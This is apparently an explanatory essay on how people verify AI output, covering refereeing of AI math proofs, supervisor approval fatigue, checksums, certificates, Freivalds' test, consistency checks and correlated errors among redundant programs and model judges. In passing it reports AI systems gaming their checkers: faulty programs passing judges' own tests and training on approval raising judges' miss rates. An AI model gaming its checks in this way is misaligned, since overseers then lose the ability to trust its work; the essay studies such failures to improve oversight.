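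Scientific American described most of the submissions as "a lot of very convincing nonsense". According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, publicly available models had produced confident proofs for all ten problems when the organisers tried them, and two survived expert review.

On 14 February, OpenAI posted ten proof attempts by an unreleased model. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that, based on feedback from experts, he and his colleagues thought six had a high chance of being correct. By 20 February, the company had withdrawn one of the six, its proof for problem 2. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that the company changed its view after the organisers' official commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. It still considered the other five likely to be correct and had several more under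 review.

Nobody had formally graded the set of ten proofs, so the number of wrong ones was unknown, and OpenAI's withdrawal of one of the six it had listed does not give a miss rate. If the other five were right and the four that OpenAI had not listed were all wrong, then five proofs were wrong and OpenAI had initially accepted one of them, a miss rate of 20 per cent. The rate would be higher if any of those four were right or any of the other five were wrong.

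*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports a "highly concealed, fatal error" about multiplicity in another attempt from the first round, a proof for problem 7 by an AI system called Aletheia. The proof also assumes that certain groups are linear, which is not true in general, but specialists accept the assumption by convention in this setting. An automated checker could easily mistake that assumption for a flaw and miss the real error, and a human reader from a neighbouring field might well do the same.

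### What formal refereeing found

For the second round, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and arranged proper refereeing. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, gave ten new problems to four systems, which returned 39 solutions. In June 2026, thirty specialists graded the solutions without being told which system had written each one. Two or three specialists rated each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit only for rejection. A mathematical error counted as minor if the referee was confident that a competent specialist could fix it and that nobody would need to check the fix.

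Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. The errors in the failed solutions were often hard to spot. Referees repeatedly found solutions that gave the routine parts of an argument in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest step, sometimes with the claim that it followed from "standard arguments". Someone who spot-checked the detailed parts would have been reassured. One rejected solution to a probability problem depended on a lemma that supposedly followed from published work, but the referees showed that the lemma was false by constructing a counterexample.

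In 12 of the 39 solutions, referees also flagged at least one citation that was wrong, invented or did not support its claim. Finding these errors takes patience more than insight, since a reader can look up the cited paper and check whether it contains the result.

Fluent writing makes AI's mathematical errors harder to notice. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Live Science in *Proof by intimidation* that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too, and would emphasise the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he said. Referees could once treat clumsy writing as a quick first warning of bad mathematics, but now they have to read the mathematics itself.

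Even specialists who read the mathematics can reach different verdicts. One referee called a solution in computability theory essentially flawless, while another asked for minor revisions to its wording. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test for automated checkers that was later built from the referee reports, using only solutions on which the referees agreed. This makes the test cleaner but may remove many of the hardest cases.

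The referees caught many serious errors, so specialist review still works on much advanced AI output. We don't know how many errors they missed, because their own verdicts serve as the ground truth. They also worked in favourable conditions. They knew they were reading AI output, which may have made them more suspicious than the people in Recchia and colleagues' experiments. Each problem also already had a human solution that another specialist had checked.

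The exercise also had no comparison group of human proofs refereed in the same way. Mathematicians miss errors in one another's work too. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1993, but a referee found a significant flaw only during peer review, and Wiles took another year to repair it. Giving referees a mix of human and AI proofs, without telling them which were which, would show whether the AI errors are harder to find than human ones.

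### Better systems in the third round

By October 2026 the systems had improved. Thirty reviewers graded five systems' solutions to ten new problems. First Proof (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, compared with five for the company's June entry. ProofCouncil, a system built by academics that calls several commercial models, rose from seven to nine solved.

The organisers also began giving negative marks for wrong answers, so that a system would score better by not answering than by bluffing. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined to answer five of the problems and solved three of the other five. Two of its five submitted solutions therefore failed, compared with three of ten for GPT-6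 Astra, which answered everything. In this small sample, declining half the problems did not make the remaining answers more trustworthy.

These results show only that the error rate fell. To learn whether the remaining errors had become harder to find, the organisers would have had to measure how long referees took to find them, or how often one referee missed an error that another caught. Even those figures would need careful comparison, because the problems and most of the referees' tasks also changed between rounds.

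### When there is more work than people can read

The refereeing took a lot of human effort. The June round required at least 78 expert reports, with at least two on each of 39 solutions. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that grading an AI solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". OpenAI's entry had produced its ten solutions in about six hours for $117. In October the corresponding cost was $36, and the organisers still needed about thirty specialists to determine which solutions were right.

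Few workplaces can assign several specialists to each piece of AI output. More often, one person supervises an AI agent, which carries out many steps by itself and asks for permission at some of them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervisors who must approve one request after another develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Meanwhile, the agent produces plans, messages and changes to files faster than anyone can read them.

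People who supervise AI cope with the work by taking shortcuts. In research that Mitchell and colleagues review, experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its stated plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other users took fluent prose or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. These shortcuts save time when the agent is right, but they miss the errors that remain after training on human approval. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, for example, faulty programs passed the judges' own tests.

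Long use of AI agents may also erode the skill needed to check their work. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to step in when the machine fails. If this applies to AI agents, reviewers could miss a growing share of errors over the years even if the errors became no subtler. Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approvals can end up in the training data of later systems.

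Mitchell and colleagues recommend countering these effects with deliberate pauses at important decisions, rotation of reviewers, and work arrangements that keep specialist skills in use. Their position paper combines other people's research and contains no new measurements. It gives good reasons to expect tired and overloaded supervisors to miss more errors, but no estimate of how many more.

Software companies can easily track the revert rate, which is the share of accepted code changes that programmers later undo. If this rate stays flat after AI agents begin writing most of the code, reviewers may still not be coping, as the following invented figures show.

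| Invented case | Changes accepted | Faulty | Found and undone | Still hidden | Revert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI agents | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 2% |
| After AI agents | 3,000 | 300 | 60 | 240 | 2% |

The share of faulty changes has doubled, from 5 to 10 per cent, but people now find only a fifth of the faults instead of two-fifths. These shifts cancel out, so the revert rate stays at 2 per cent while the number of hidden faults rises from 30 to 240. The revert rate would also have stayed flat if neither the quality of the code nor the reviewing had changed.

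A flat revert rate is still useful evidence against a surge of obvious faults that break a product within days and force programmers to undo the change. It is much weaker evidence against hidden faults, such as a security hole that nobody has exploited yet. Programmers also fix many faults by adding a new change instead of undoing the old one, and they undo some changes that were never faulty. To find out whether hidden faults had become more common, a company could have specialists closely examine random samples of accepted changes from before and after the agents arrived.

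### Errors that no study can count

Even that audit would count only the faults its specialists could find, and the same limit applies to all the evidence on human checking. Recchia and colleagues relied on subject experts to confirm the right answers, and First Proof relied on its referees. If the experts share a mistake with the AI system, they will mark its wrong answer as correct. OpenAI's proof for problem 2 would have stayed on the company's list of likely successes if nobody outside the company had found fault with it.

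Statistical methods can estimate some of what reviewers have missed. Suppose two people check a manuscript separately. The first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the errors the first one found. If the second reviewer also found half of all the errors, those 10 are half of a total of about 20. Together the reviewers found 16, so about 4 remain.

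Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from repeated trapping, and it works only if every animal can be trapped. If the manuscript also contains 30 errors that neither reviewer can recognise, both lists stay the same and the calculation still gives a total of 20.

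## When is an answer easier to check than to produce?

A reviewer who can't recognise a mistake by reading may still catch it with a quick test. One of the oldest is casting out nines, which an Indian mathematical work of about 950 describes as a way to check arithmetic. To check a multiplication, the reviewer adds up the digits of each number, and keeps adding until a single digit is left. For 347 × 62, the digits of 347 add up to 14 and then to 5, and those of 62 add up to 8. Since 5 × 8 is 40, and 4 + 0 is 4, the digits of the correct product must also reduce to 4.

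The correct product is 21,514, whose digits add up to 13 and then to 4. If a clerk writes 21,614 instead, the digits reduce to 5, so the answer must be wrong, but the test doesn't show which digit to correct. If the clerk swaps two digits and writes 21,154, the digits still reduce to 4 and the test misses the error. The test works because a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by nine. It therefore misses any error that changes the product by a multiple of nine, including every swap of digits and about one random error in nine.

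### Checksums

A checksum uses a similar calculation to detect changes in data. The sender computes a short value from a file and sends it along, and the receiver recomputes it from the file that arrives. If the two values differ, something changed on the way. A checksum of *n* bits can take 2ⁿ values, so if the calculation mixes the data well, a random change leaves the checksum the same about once in 2ⁿ times, which is once in 65,536 for 16 bits and about once in 4.3 billion for 32 bits.

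These odds apply only to accidental errors. Someone can deliberately get a false product past casting out nines by raising one digit by one and lowering another by one, and ordinary checksums allow similar tricks. A cryptographic hash is a longer value, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. It therefore reveals deliberate changes to a file, provided the receiver gets the genuine hash from a source the cheat can't tamper with.

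Checksums and hashes show only that data are unchanged, because they are calculated from the data themselves. If a nurse enters a patient's weight as 7 kilograms instead of 70, hospital computers can copy the record for years and the checksum will match every time. Casting out nines, by contrast, can expose a wrong product because the expected digit comes from the question, 347 × 62. A checksum can confirm that an AI system's answer reached the user intact, but not that the answer is correct.

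### Certificates

A certificate is extra information that comes with an answer and makes it easier to check. For example, if a program reports that 8,051 is not a prime number, someone checking this by trying each prime in turn would make 22 unsuccessful divisions before reaching 83. If the program also reports that 8,051 is 83 × 97, a single multiplication confirms its answer.

The gap between checking the factors of a number and finding them grows enormously with the size of the number. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) describes multiplying two primes of 1,000 digits each and asking someone else to recover them from the product. Checking a proposed pair takes a split second, but finding the pair is practically impossible, and internet security depends on this difference.

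The person checking doesn't need to trust whoever found the factors or know how they did it. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, makes this point about quantum computers, which are prone to errors. If a quantum computer returns the wrong factors, an ordinary computer can detect this by multiplying them, and the quantum computer can try again. A system that is right only one time in ten would need ten attempts on average, but nobody would use its wrong answers. When the check is easy and perfect, a high error rate takes more time and computing power but does no other harm.

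A certificate settles only the question it was made for. A list of distances can prove that a delivery route is shorter than 200 kilometres, but not that no shorter route exists. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to code, although a visitor can quickly check whether it is working. This check is limited in the same way, because the visitor can see that the photographs load, but not whether strangers can read the private messages.

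Much of what people ask of AI comes with no usable proof that it is correct. O'Reilly describes how Tim Bray read his own AI-generated biography on the online encyclopedia Grokipedia and found some big errors and many subtle ones that nobody else would have detected. The biography's references should have let any reader check it, but some of them did not support the text at all.

How easily a task can be checked also affects how good AI systems become at it. O'Reilly quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who argues that more verifiable tasks are easier to automate because developers can train a system directly on the result of the check. If he is right, the most capable systems will appear first on tasks where their errors are easiest to catch. This becomes a problem when people take success on those tasks as a reason to trust the same systems on tasks that are harder to check.

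### Checking one run of a program

Most programs do not supply certificates, but a second program can sometimes check their answers anyway. The classic treatment of this approach is Blum and Kannan's *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). The second program checks whether the answer to one particular question is right, not whether the first program would answer every question correctly.

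Sorting is a simple case. After a program puts a million names into alphabetical order, a checker can go through the list once to confirm that no name belongs before the one above it. The checker must also confirm that the list contains the same names as the original, since otherwise a program could pass by returning an empty list. If the list passes both tests, it is right, even if the program has a fault that would make it sort some other list wrongly.

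A research grant abstract on Grantome compares this approach with the two traditional ones, which are proving that a program is correct for all inputs and testing it on examples. Such a proof is hard to produce, and testing gives no mathematical guarantee about untested inputs. A checker gives a precise guarantee about each answer, and designing one is only as difficult as designing a method to solve the problem.

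Some checkers work by running the program on related inputs. Suppose a program claims that two wiring diagrams are different, meaning that no relabelling of the parts would turn one into the other. There may be no short proof of this claim to check. Instead, the checker secretly picks one of the diagrams at random, shuffles its labels, and uses the program to test whether the result matches the first diagram. If the two diagrams differ, a correct program will always identify which one was picked. If they are the same apart from their labels, the shuffled diagram is equally likely to have come from either, so the program can only be right by chance. If the test is repeated 20 times, the chance of it being right every time is less than one in a million.

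Related methods can even compute right answers from a program that is sometimes wrong, as long as its errors are rare enough.

### Freivalds' test

In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check the result of matrix multiplication, a calculation that modern AI systems perform in vast quantities. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply two matrices, a program takes each row of the first with each column of the second, multiplies their matching entries, and adds the results. If *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The bottom right entry, for example, is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8, or 50.

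Suppose a faulty program returns a matrix *C* with 51 in place of 50. Freivalds' test chooses a random vector, here a pair of numbers that are each 0 or 1. It multiplies *B* by the vector, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares this with *C* times the same vector. If *C* were the correct product, the two results would always agree.

| Random vector | *B* × vector | *A* × (*B* × vector) | *C* × vector | Outcome |
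|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error exposed |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error exposed |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |

The vector (1, 0) misses the error because it multiplies the second column, where the error is, by zero. Half of the four possible vectors expose the error. For a matrix of any size, at least half of the possible vectors will expose any error, because they can be arranged in pairs that differ only in the position matching a wrong entry's column. Switching from one vector in a pair to the other changes the gap between the two results by exactly the size of the error, so the gap cannot be zero for both, and at least one of them exposes the error.

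One round therefore misses an error with a probability of at most one half. The chance that 20 rounds, each with a fresh random vector, all miss it is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. A correct product always passes. The test also takes far less computation than repeating the multiplication. Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns by the schoolbook method takes a trillion multiplications, while 20 rounds of the test take about 6 billion.

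This guarantee is much stronger than anything known about human reviewers. It covers every wrong product, whether the error came from a faulty chip or from someone trying to cheat, as long as nobody can predict the random vectors. If a developer always used the vector (1, 0), a system could pass every time with products whose second column was wrong. When the vectors are unpredictable, training a system to pass the test cannot push the miss rate above its limit, whereas training on the approval of a fixed judge raised the judge's miss rate in Zhou's experiments.

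A low miss rate matters even more when a system can keep trying until something passes. Suppose a program is right once in 100 attempts, and a one-round test misses half of its errors. Of every 100 attempts, the test accepts the correct one and about 50 wrong ones, so about 98 per cent of accepted answers are wrong. With 20 rounds, fewer than 1 accepted answer in 10,000 is wrong.

Even a perfect check of this kind doesn't show whether *A* and *B* were the right matrices to multiply. Cook, in *Automation and Validation*, describes a similar gap in collision-avoidance software for aircraft, which he examined while working for Amazon's drone programme. Its designers had formally proved that the software worked, but the proof assumed, among other things, that two objects were flying at precisely constant velocity and at precisely the same altitude, which real aircraft don't do. Cook thinks people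 are far more likely to prove the wrong thing than to be misled by an error in the program that checks the proof.

### Consistency checks

Freivalds' test requires a definition of the right answer that is exact enough for a program to apply, and forecasts and bail decisions have none. A consistency check instead tests whether several answers obey a rule that correct answers must obey. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup at 50 per cent. The model must then give Argentina at least a 50 per cent chance of getting through the group stage, whatever the true chances are, because the team can't win without doing so. If it gives 40 per cent, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the check doesn't reveal which.

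The general form of the rule has two parts that people can verify. The first is a relation between the questions, such as one event being impossible without another. The second is a relation that must then hold between the true answers, whatever they are. If the system's answers violate this second relation even once, at least one of them is wrong.

Fluri and colleagues tested whether evaluations were consistent in chess, where programs are already superhuman. Besides playing the move that Leela Chess Zero recommended, they used rules that follow from the game. If a player has only one legal move, making it should not change the evaluation. Swapping White's and Black's positions should not change it either. Nor should rotating the board when there are no pawns and castling is impossible, because the remaining pieces move alike in every direction.

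Leela obeyed these rules most of the time. Rotating or reflecting the board changed the evaluation by more than 0.5, on the scale from −1 to 1, in 0.09 per cent of 200,000 randomly generated positions without pawns. Playing a forced move caused a change that large in about 0.01 per cent of 400,000 positions from real games, and swapping the colours did so in even fewer. But some of the failures were severe. Rotating or reflecting the board changed a player's estimated chance of winning by as much as 69 per cent.

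More computing power reduced these failures slowly. When Fluri and colleagues let Leela examine eight times as many continuations, it still had between a seventh and a third as many failures. They also searched for failures with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the positions that cause the most trouble. It found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. As systems get better, random checks may find almost nothing even though bad failures still exist. Fluri and colleagues doubt that even a directed search will always find the important ones efficiently.

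Their second task was forecasting, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They wrote or collected 380 questions about future events and tested whether the forecasts followed four rules. The probabilities that an event will and will not happen must add up to one. Rewording a question should not change the forecast. Some quantities can move in only one direction, so the predicted world record for the men's 100 metres can't get slower over time. Finally, forecasts must obey Bayes' rule. For two events A and B, the chance of A times the chance of B given A must equal the chance of B times the chance of A given B, because both give the chance that A and B will both happen.

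| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to one | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording changes nothing | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and running totals move one way | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Fluri and colleagues asked exactly the same question four times and found that random variation in the models' answers accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations.

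GPT-4 was much more consistent than its predecessor on every rule except Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues take this as a sign that more complicated checks could keep exposing failures as models improve, but their scoring may explain part of the result. They counted forecasts for an event and its opposite as a strong violation if the sum differed from 100% by more than 20 percentage points. For Bayes' rule, they took the square root of the gap before applying the same threshold, so a gap of just over 4 points was enough. The figures can therefore be used to compare the two models on the same rule, but not to compare different rules.

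The third task was legal judgement. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the criminal records of 1,560 real suspects and asked whether each should get bail. They then made each record better or worse, for example by adding earlier crimes, and asked again. In 78 cases, or 5 per cent, the model refused bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. A lawyer can see that the model made a mistake in these cases without knowing the right decision.

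They also tested a model trained to predict whether courts would find a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Rewording a randomly chosen fact changed the model's prediction only when it had been borderline. Rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily reversed half of its predictions of no violation. As in chess, searching for the system's weak points revealed far more inconsistencies than random testing.

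*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, a follow-up from December 2024, has a larger set of rules for testing forecasts, including one that links four forecasts at once. The chances of two events must add up to the chance that at least one happens plus the chance that both do. If a model puts the chances of two events at 50 and 40 per cent, and the chance of both at 20 per cent, it must put the chance of at least one at 70 per cent. Longer rules like this are harder to satisfy by accident, and a program can generate many questions for them.

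### Consistently wrong answers

Answers can be consistent with one another and still be wrong. A thermometer that always reads five degrees too high will pass every consistency check on its own readings. It will show noon as warmer than midnight, and its weekly average will match its daily figures. The error appears only when someone compares it with another thermometer. Similarly, a model that refused bail to every suspect would pass a check that a worse criminal record never improves a suspect's chance of bail, and a forecaster could obey every law of probability while being badly wrong about the world.

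Fluri and colleagues write that finding no violations does not mean there are no errors, and that future models which pass simple checks should not be trusted absolutely. For example, GPT-3.5-turbo was far more consistent on bail decisions than in forecasting, probably because each bail case contained only a few facts and the model could apply a simple rule to them. Its decisions could be consistent even if that rule was a bad one.

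Accountants have long had the same problem. In double-entry bookkeeping, a clerk records every payment twice, and the two sets of entries must balance. Comparing them exposes a payment entered only once, but not one entered twice under the wrong customer's name. Cook calls such checks necessary but not sufficient.

Training could also widen the gap. If developers rewarded consistent answers, they would remove the errors that break the consistency rules and keep those that don't, much as happens with training on human approval. Fluri and colleagues tried a milder version of this by instructing GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. This made the model more consistent about opposites but not in general. Strong violations of the rule about opposites fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but violations for reworded questions rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent, and violations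 of Bayes' rule did not change significantly.

This suggests keeping some rules out of training and using them only for testing. If a model that has learned to satisfy ten rules does equally well on ten others, its picture of the world is probably more coherent, though it may still be false.

The method also doesn't apply to forecasts that can affect the outcome they predict. A published prediction that a bank will fail may cause customers to withdraw their money and bring about the failure. Two forecasts of the same event can then differ without either being mistaken, because each would change what people do. Fluri and colleagues say their framework cannot currently handle such predictions, and regard the problem as critical for superhuman systems that people use to make important decisions.

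### Is checking usually easier?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has claimed that people could not check an AI system's most consequential outputs. Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, calls this claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident" in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022). He argues that it does not fit practical experience in research and development, where checking is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

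Some answers are easier to check than to produce. It was much easier for physicists to confirm that general relativity explained Mercury's orbit than it would have been to invent the theory. Engineers can test a new computer chip in far less time than it takes to design one. If AI systems proposed ways to make AI safer, researchers might likewise recognise a good proposal that they could not have come up with themselves.

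John Wentworth, who also works on alignment, has answered that checking is not always easier than producing, using a counterexample from computer science. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop. For example, it takes only a few lines to write a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether this program would ever stop, because the question of whether such a number exists has been open since 1742.

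This refutes a universal rule, but Christiano made a claim about what usually happens in practice. Wentworth's other argument is more relevant to that claim. He thinks that in most fields the hard part is knowing which questions to ask, and that someone without expertise will not know what to look for in an expert's work. A business owner who orders an app can see whether the buttons work, but if the owner doesn't know that passwords need special protection, a contractor could store them in plain text without the owner noticing. Specifying the app fully enough for a program to check it might take as long as writing the app.

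In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Christiano about AI to how easy it is to check answers. His best guess is that Christiano believes checking is generally easy, which is a stronger claim than the slogan that checking an answer is easier than producing one. If Wentworth also believed checking was generally easy, he would think it made sense to hand alignment research over to AI systems.

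Work can be easier to check than to produce and still be hard to check. Suppose an AI system completes a project that would have taken people 10,000 years of labour, and that checking the result takes 1 per cent as much work. Checking would still take 100 years of labour. Christiano's evidence from research and development is good evidence that checking is easier than producing. But it comes mostly from work that people produced at human speed for other people to use, so it is weaker evidence that checking would be easy enough to keep up with a superhuman system.

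It can also be easier to confirm that a flaw exists than to confirm that none does. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood pointed out a flaw. The flaw had been hard to find, but once Heawood had shown where the argument failed, other mathematicians could confirm it quickly. Similarly, searching a large program for a security hole may take months, but someone who has found one can prove it by breaking in.

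Optimists suggest that people could use AI systems to search for flaws and then check only the flaws the systems report. Debate between AI systems builds on this idea. Optimists also point to contests in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, because even a layperson can often see the trick once someone points it out. Sceptics reply that confirming the reported flaws does not show that the systems found them all, since some may be too well hidden for anyone to notice. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that some flaws can be hidden from every efficient test.

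Experiments could settle part of this disagreement. Researchers can plant increasingly subtle flaws in software and measure how long experts take to find each one, and how long they take to confirm it once someone has pointed it out. If confirmation stayed quick while the search became very long, the optimists' hopes would look well founded, at least for software, where a demonstration can settle whether a flaw is real.

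### Rejecting whatever cannot be checked

The halting problem can be avoided in practice. Someone who asks for a program that stops can reject one whose stopping depends on an unsolved problem about even numbers and primes, and ask for one that obviously stops, such as a program that counts to 1,000. People who receive work from an AI system can likewise reject anything that isn't clearly checkable, whether or not it is correct.

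Website owners already do something like this. Many sites don't let visitors post raw HTML, the code that controls how a web page looks and behaves, because it is hard to be sure that a piece of HTML is harmless. They accept a much simpler format instead, which lets visitors make text bold or add a link but do little damage. Visitors have less control over how their posts look, but the owners no longer have to work out whether a piece of HTML is safe.

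In other settings, the rule may eliminate most of a system's value. In an invented example, a system gives 1,000 answers, 95 per cent of which are right, and reviewers can check 400 of the 1,000 perfectly.

| Invented case, 1,000 answers | Right | Wrong | What reviewers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly checkable | 380 | 20 | Accept the right ones, reject the wrong ones |
| Not plainly checkable | 570 | 30 | Reject them all |

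The reviewers reject all 30 wrong answers, but they also reject 570 correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error would do. It makes sense if a single wrong answer could release a dangerous pathogen, but not if the system recommends films.

The losses are likely to be largest where a system is furthest ahead of people. If a chess coach let a pupil play only the computer moves the coach could justify, the pupil would benefit from good moves the coach had overlooked but could recognise. However, the pupil would never play the moves that were too deep for the coach to understand. Likewise, a hospital that followed only the AI recommendations its doctors could confirm would reject the correct prescription in Manheim's example, which the doctors wrongly believed would harm the patient.

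The rule also relies on people knowing when they have failed to check something. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment who grew surer of GPT-4's wrong answers would not have sent those answers back as uncheckable, because they thought they had checked them. A test determines whether factors or a matrix product pass, but a person has to decide whether the reasoning in a legal argument or a safety assessment is clear enough to accept, and wrong reasoning may seem clearer than correct reasoning if it is better written.

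Some questions may have no plainly checkable answer. A company deciding whether a new AI system is safe to release can ask its AI researchers for simpler arguments and more decisive experiments. If it can't check any of the results, a rule of relying only on checkable answers means not releasing the system. The company would lose the revenue, and a competitor with a looser standard might release a similar system anyway.

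## Do several checkers protect better than one?

When one check isn't reliable enough, organisations usually add another. A bank may require two officials to approve a large payment, and a journal may send a paper to three referees. How much each extra checker helps depends on whether it misses the same errors as the others.

### What a shared blind spot does

Suppose three reviewers each miss 10 per cent of errors. Their misses are independent if knowing what one reviewer missed gives no clue to what the others missed. The second reviewer then misses a tenth of the errors that got past the first, and the third misses a tenth of what remains. The share of errors that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent.

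Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that all three share. Of 1,000 errors, 50 fall in the blind spot, and all three reviewers miss them. Each reviewer also misses 50 of the other 950, or one in 19, and these misses are independent. All three miss about 0.14 of those 950 errors (950 ÷ 19³). About 50.1 errors, or 5.01 per cent, therefore get past all three reviewers. Anyone who tested the reviewers one at a time would still measure a miss rate of 10 per cent for each.

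| Number of reviewers | Errors that all miss, if misses are independent | Errors that all miss, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.00% |

Adding more similar reviewers cannot reduce the share of missed errors below 5 per cent, because they share a blind spot. A fourth reviewer with different habits would help much more, even if less careful. If that reviewer misses 20 per cent of errors both inside and outside the blind spot, only about 1 per cent of all errors get past all four.

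A shared blind spot is one source of common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail together for the same reason. Two smoke alarms on the same circuit will both stay silent if a fire cuts the power, however reliable each one is.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Duplicate hardware works well because parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that this doesn't automatically carry over to software, where failures come from faults in the design. N-version programming, which dates from the late 1970s, was meant to address this. Several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the answer most of them give. Its advocates expected separate teams to make different mistakes.

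*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that expectation. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked separately and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of an extensively tested reference program.

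Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million cases, and one Irvine program failed on all 323 of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

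About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program. Some of these shared faults came from gaps in the programmers' mathematics. Each program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds its figures.

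Voting still made the system more reliable. An average version failed on about 700 cases in a million, while a majority of an average group of three failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently, a majority would have failed on only about 1 in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about 40.

### The dispute over the experiment

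Algirdas Avizienis, an advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students argued that the experiment had used a casual programming process and too little testing. They thought a more rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

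In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that the UCLA papers counted identical faults but did not test whether failures were independent. Different faults can still make two programs fail on the same difficult input, and a vote depends only on the programs' outputs. They also argued that the UCLA programs had little chance to differ because the 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms.

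A larger experiment led by NASA later supported Knight and Leveson's finding that program versions do not fail independently. It used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to the one at UCLA, and one of the critics was on the team. Both experiments used students and fairly small programs. Knight and Leveson concluded only that engineers should not calculate a system's reliability as if its versions failed independently, and they never claimed that N-version programming was useless.

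Experiments can't settle whether that calculation is safe for the most critical systems. American aviation rules, as Knight and Leveson describe them, allow critical systems in airliners no more than about one failure in a billion hours of operation, or over 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible test could establish independence at that level, and that the arguments for assuming it are too weak.

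### Language models that make the same mistakes

Cost used to limit N-version programming, since three programs cost about three times as much as one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun experimenting with many versions again now that language models write programs cheaply. Developers also use panels of models to judge other models' answers. In both cases, the benefit depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

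*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random. Some agreement above chance is to be expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. But when a wrong option fools every checker, none of them catches the error, whatever made the option tempting.

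Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others without an answer key. The graders overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers when they had made the same mistake. They underrated stronger models because they could not give credit for right answers to questions they had got wrong themselves.

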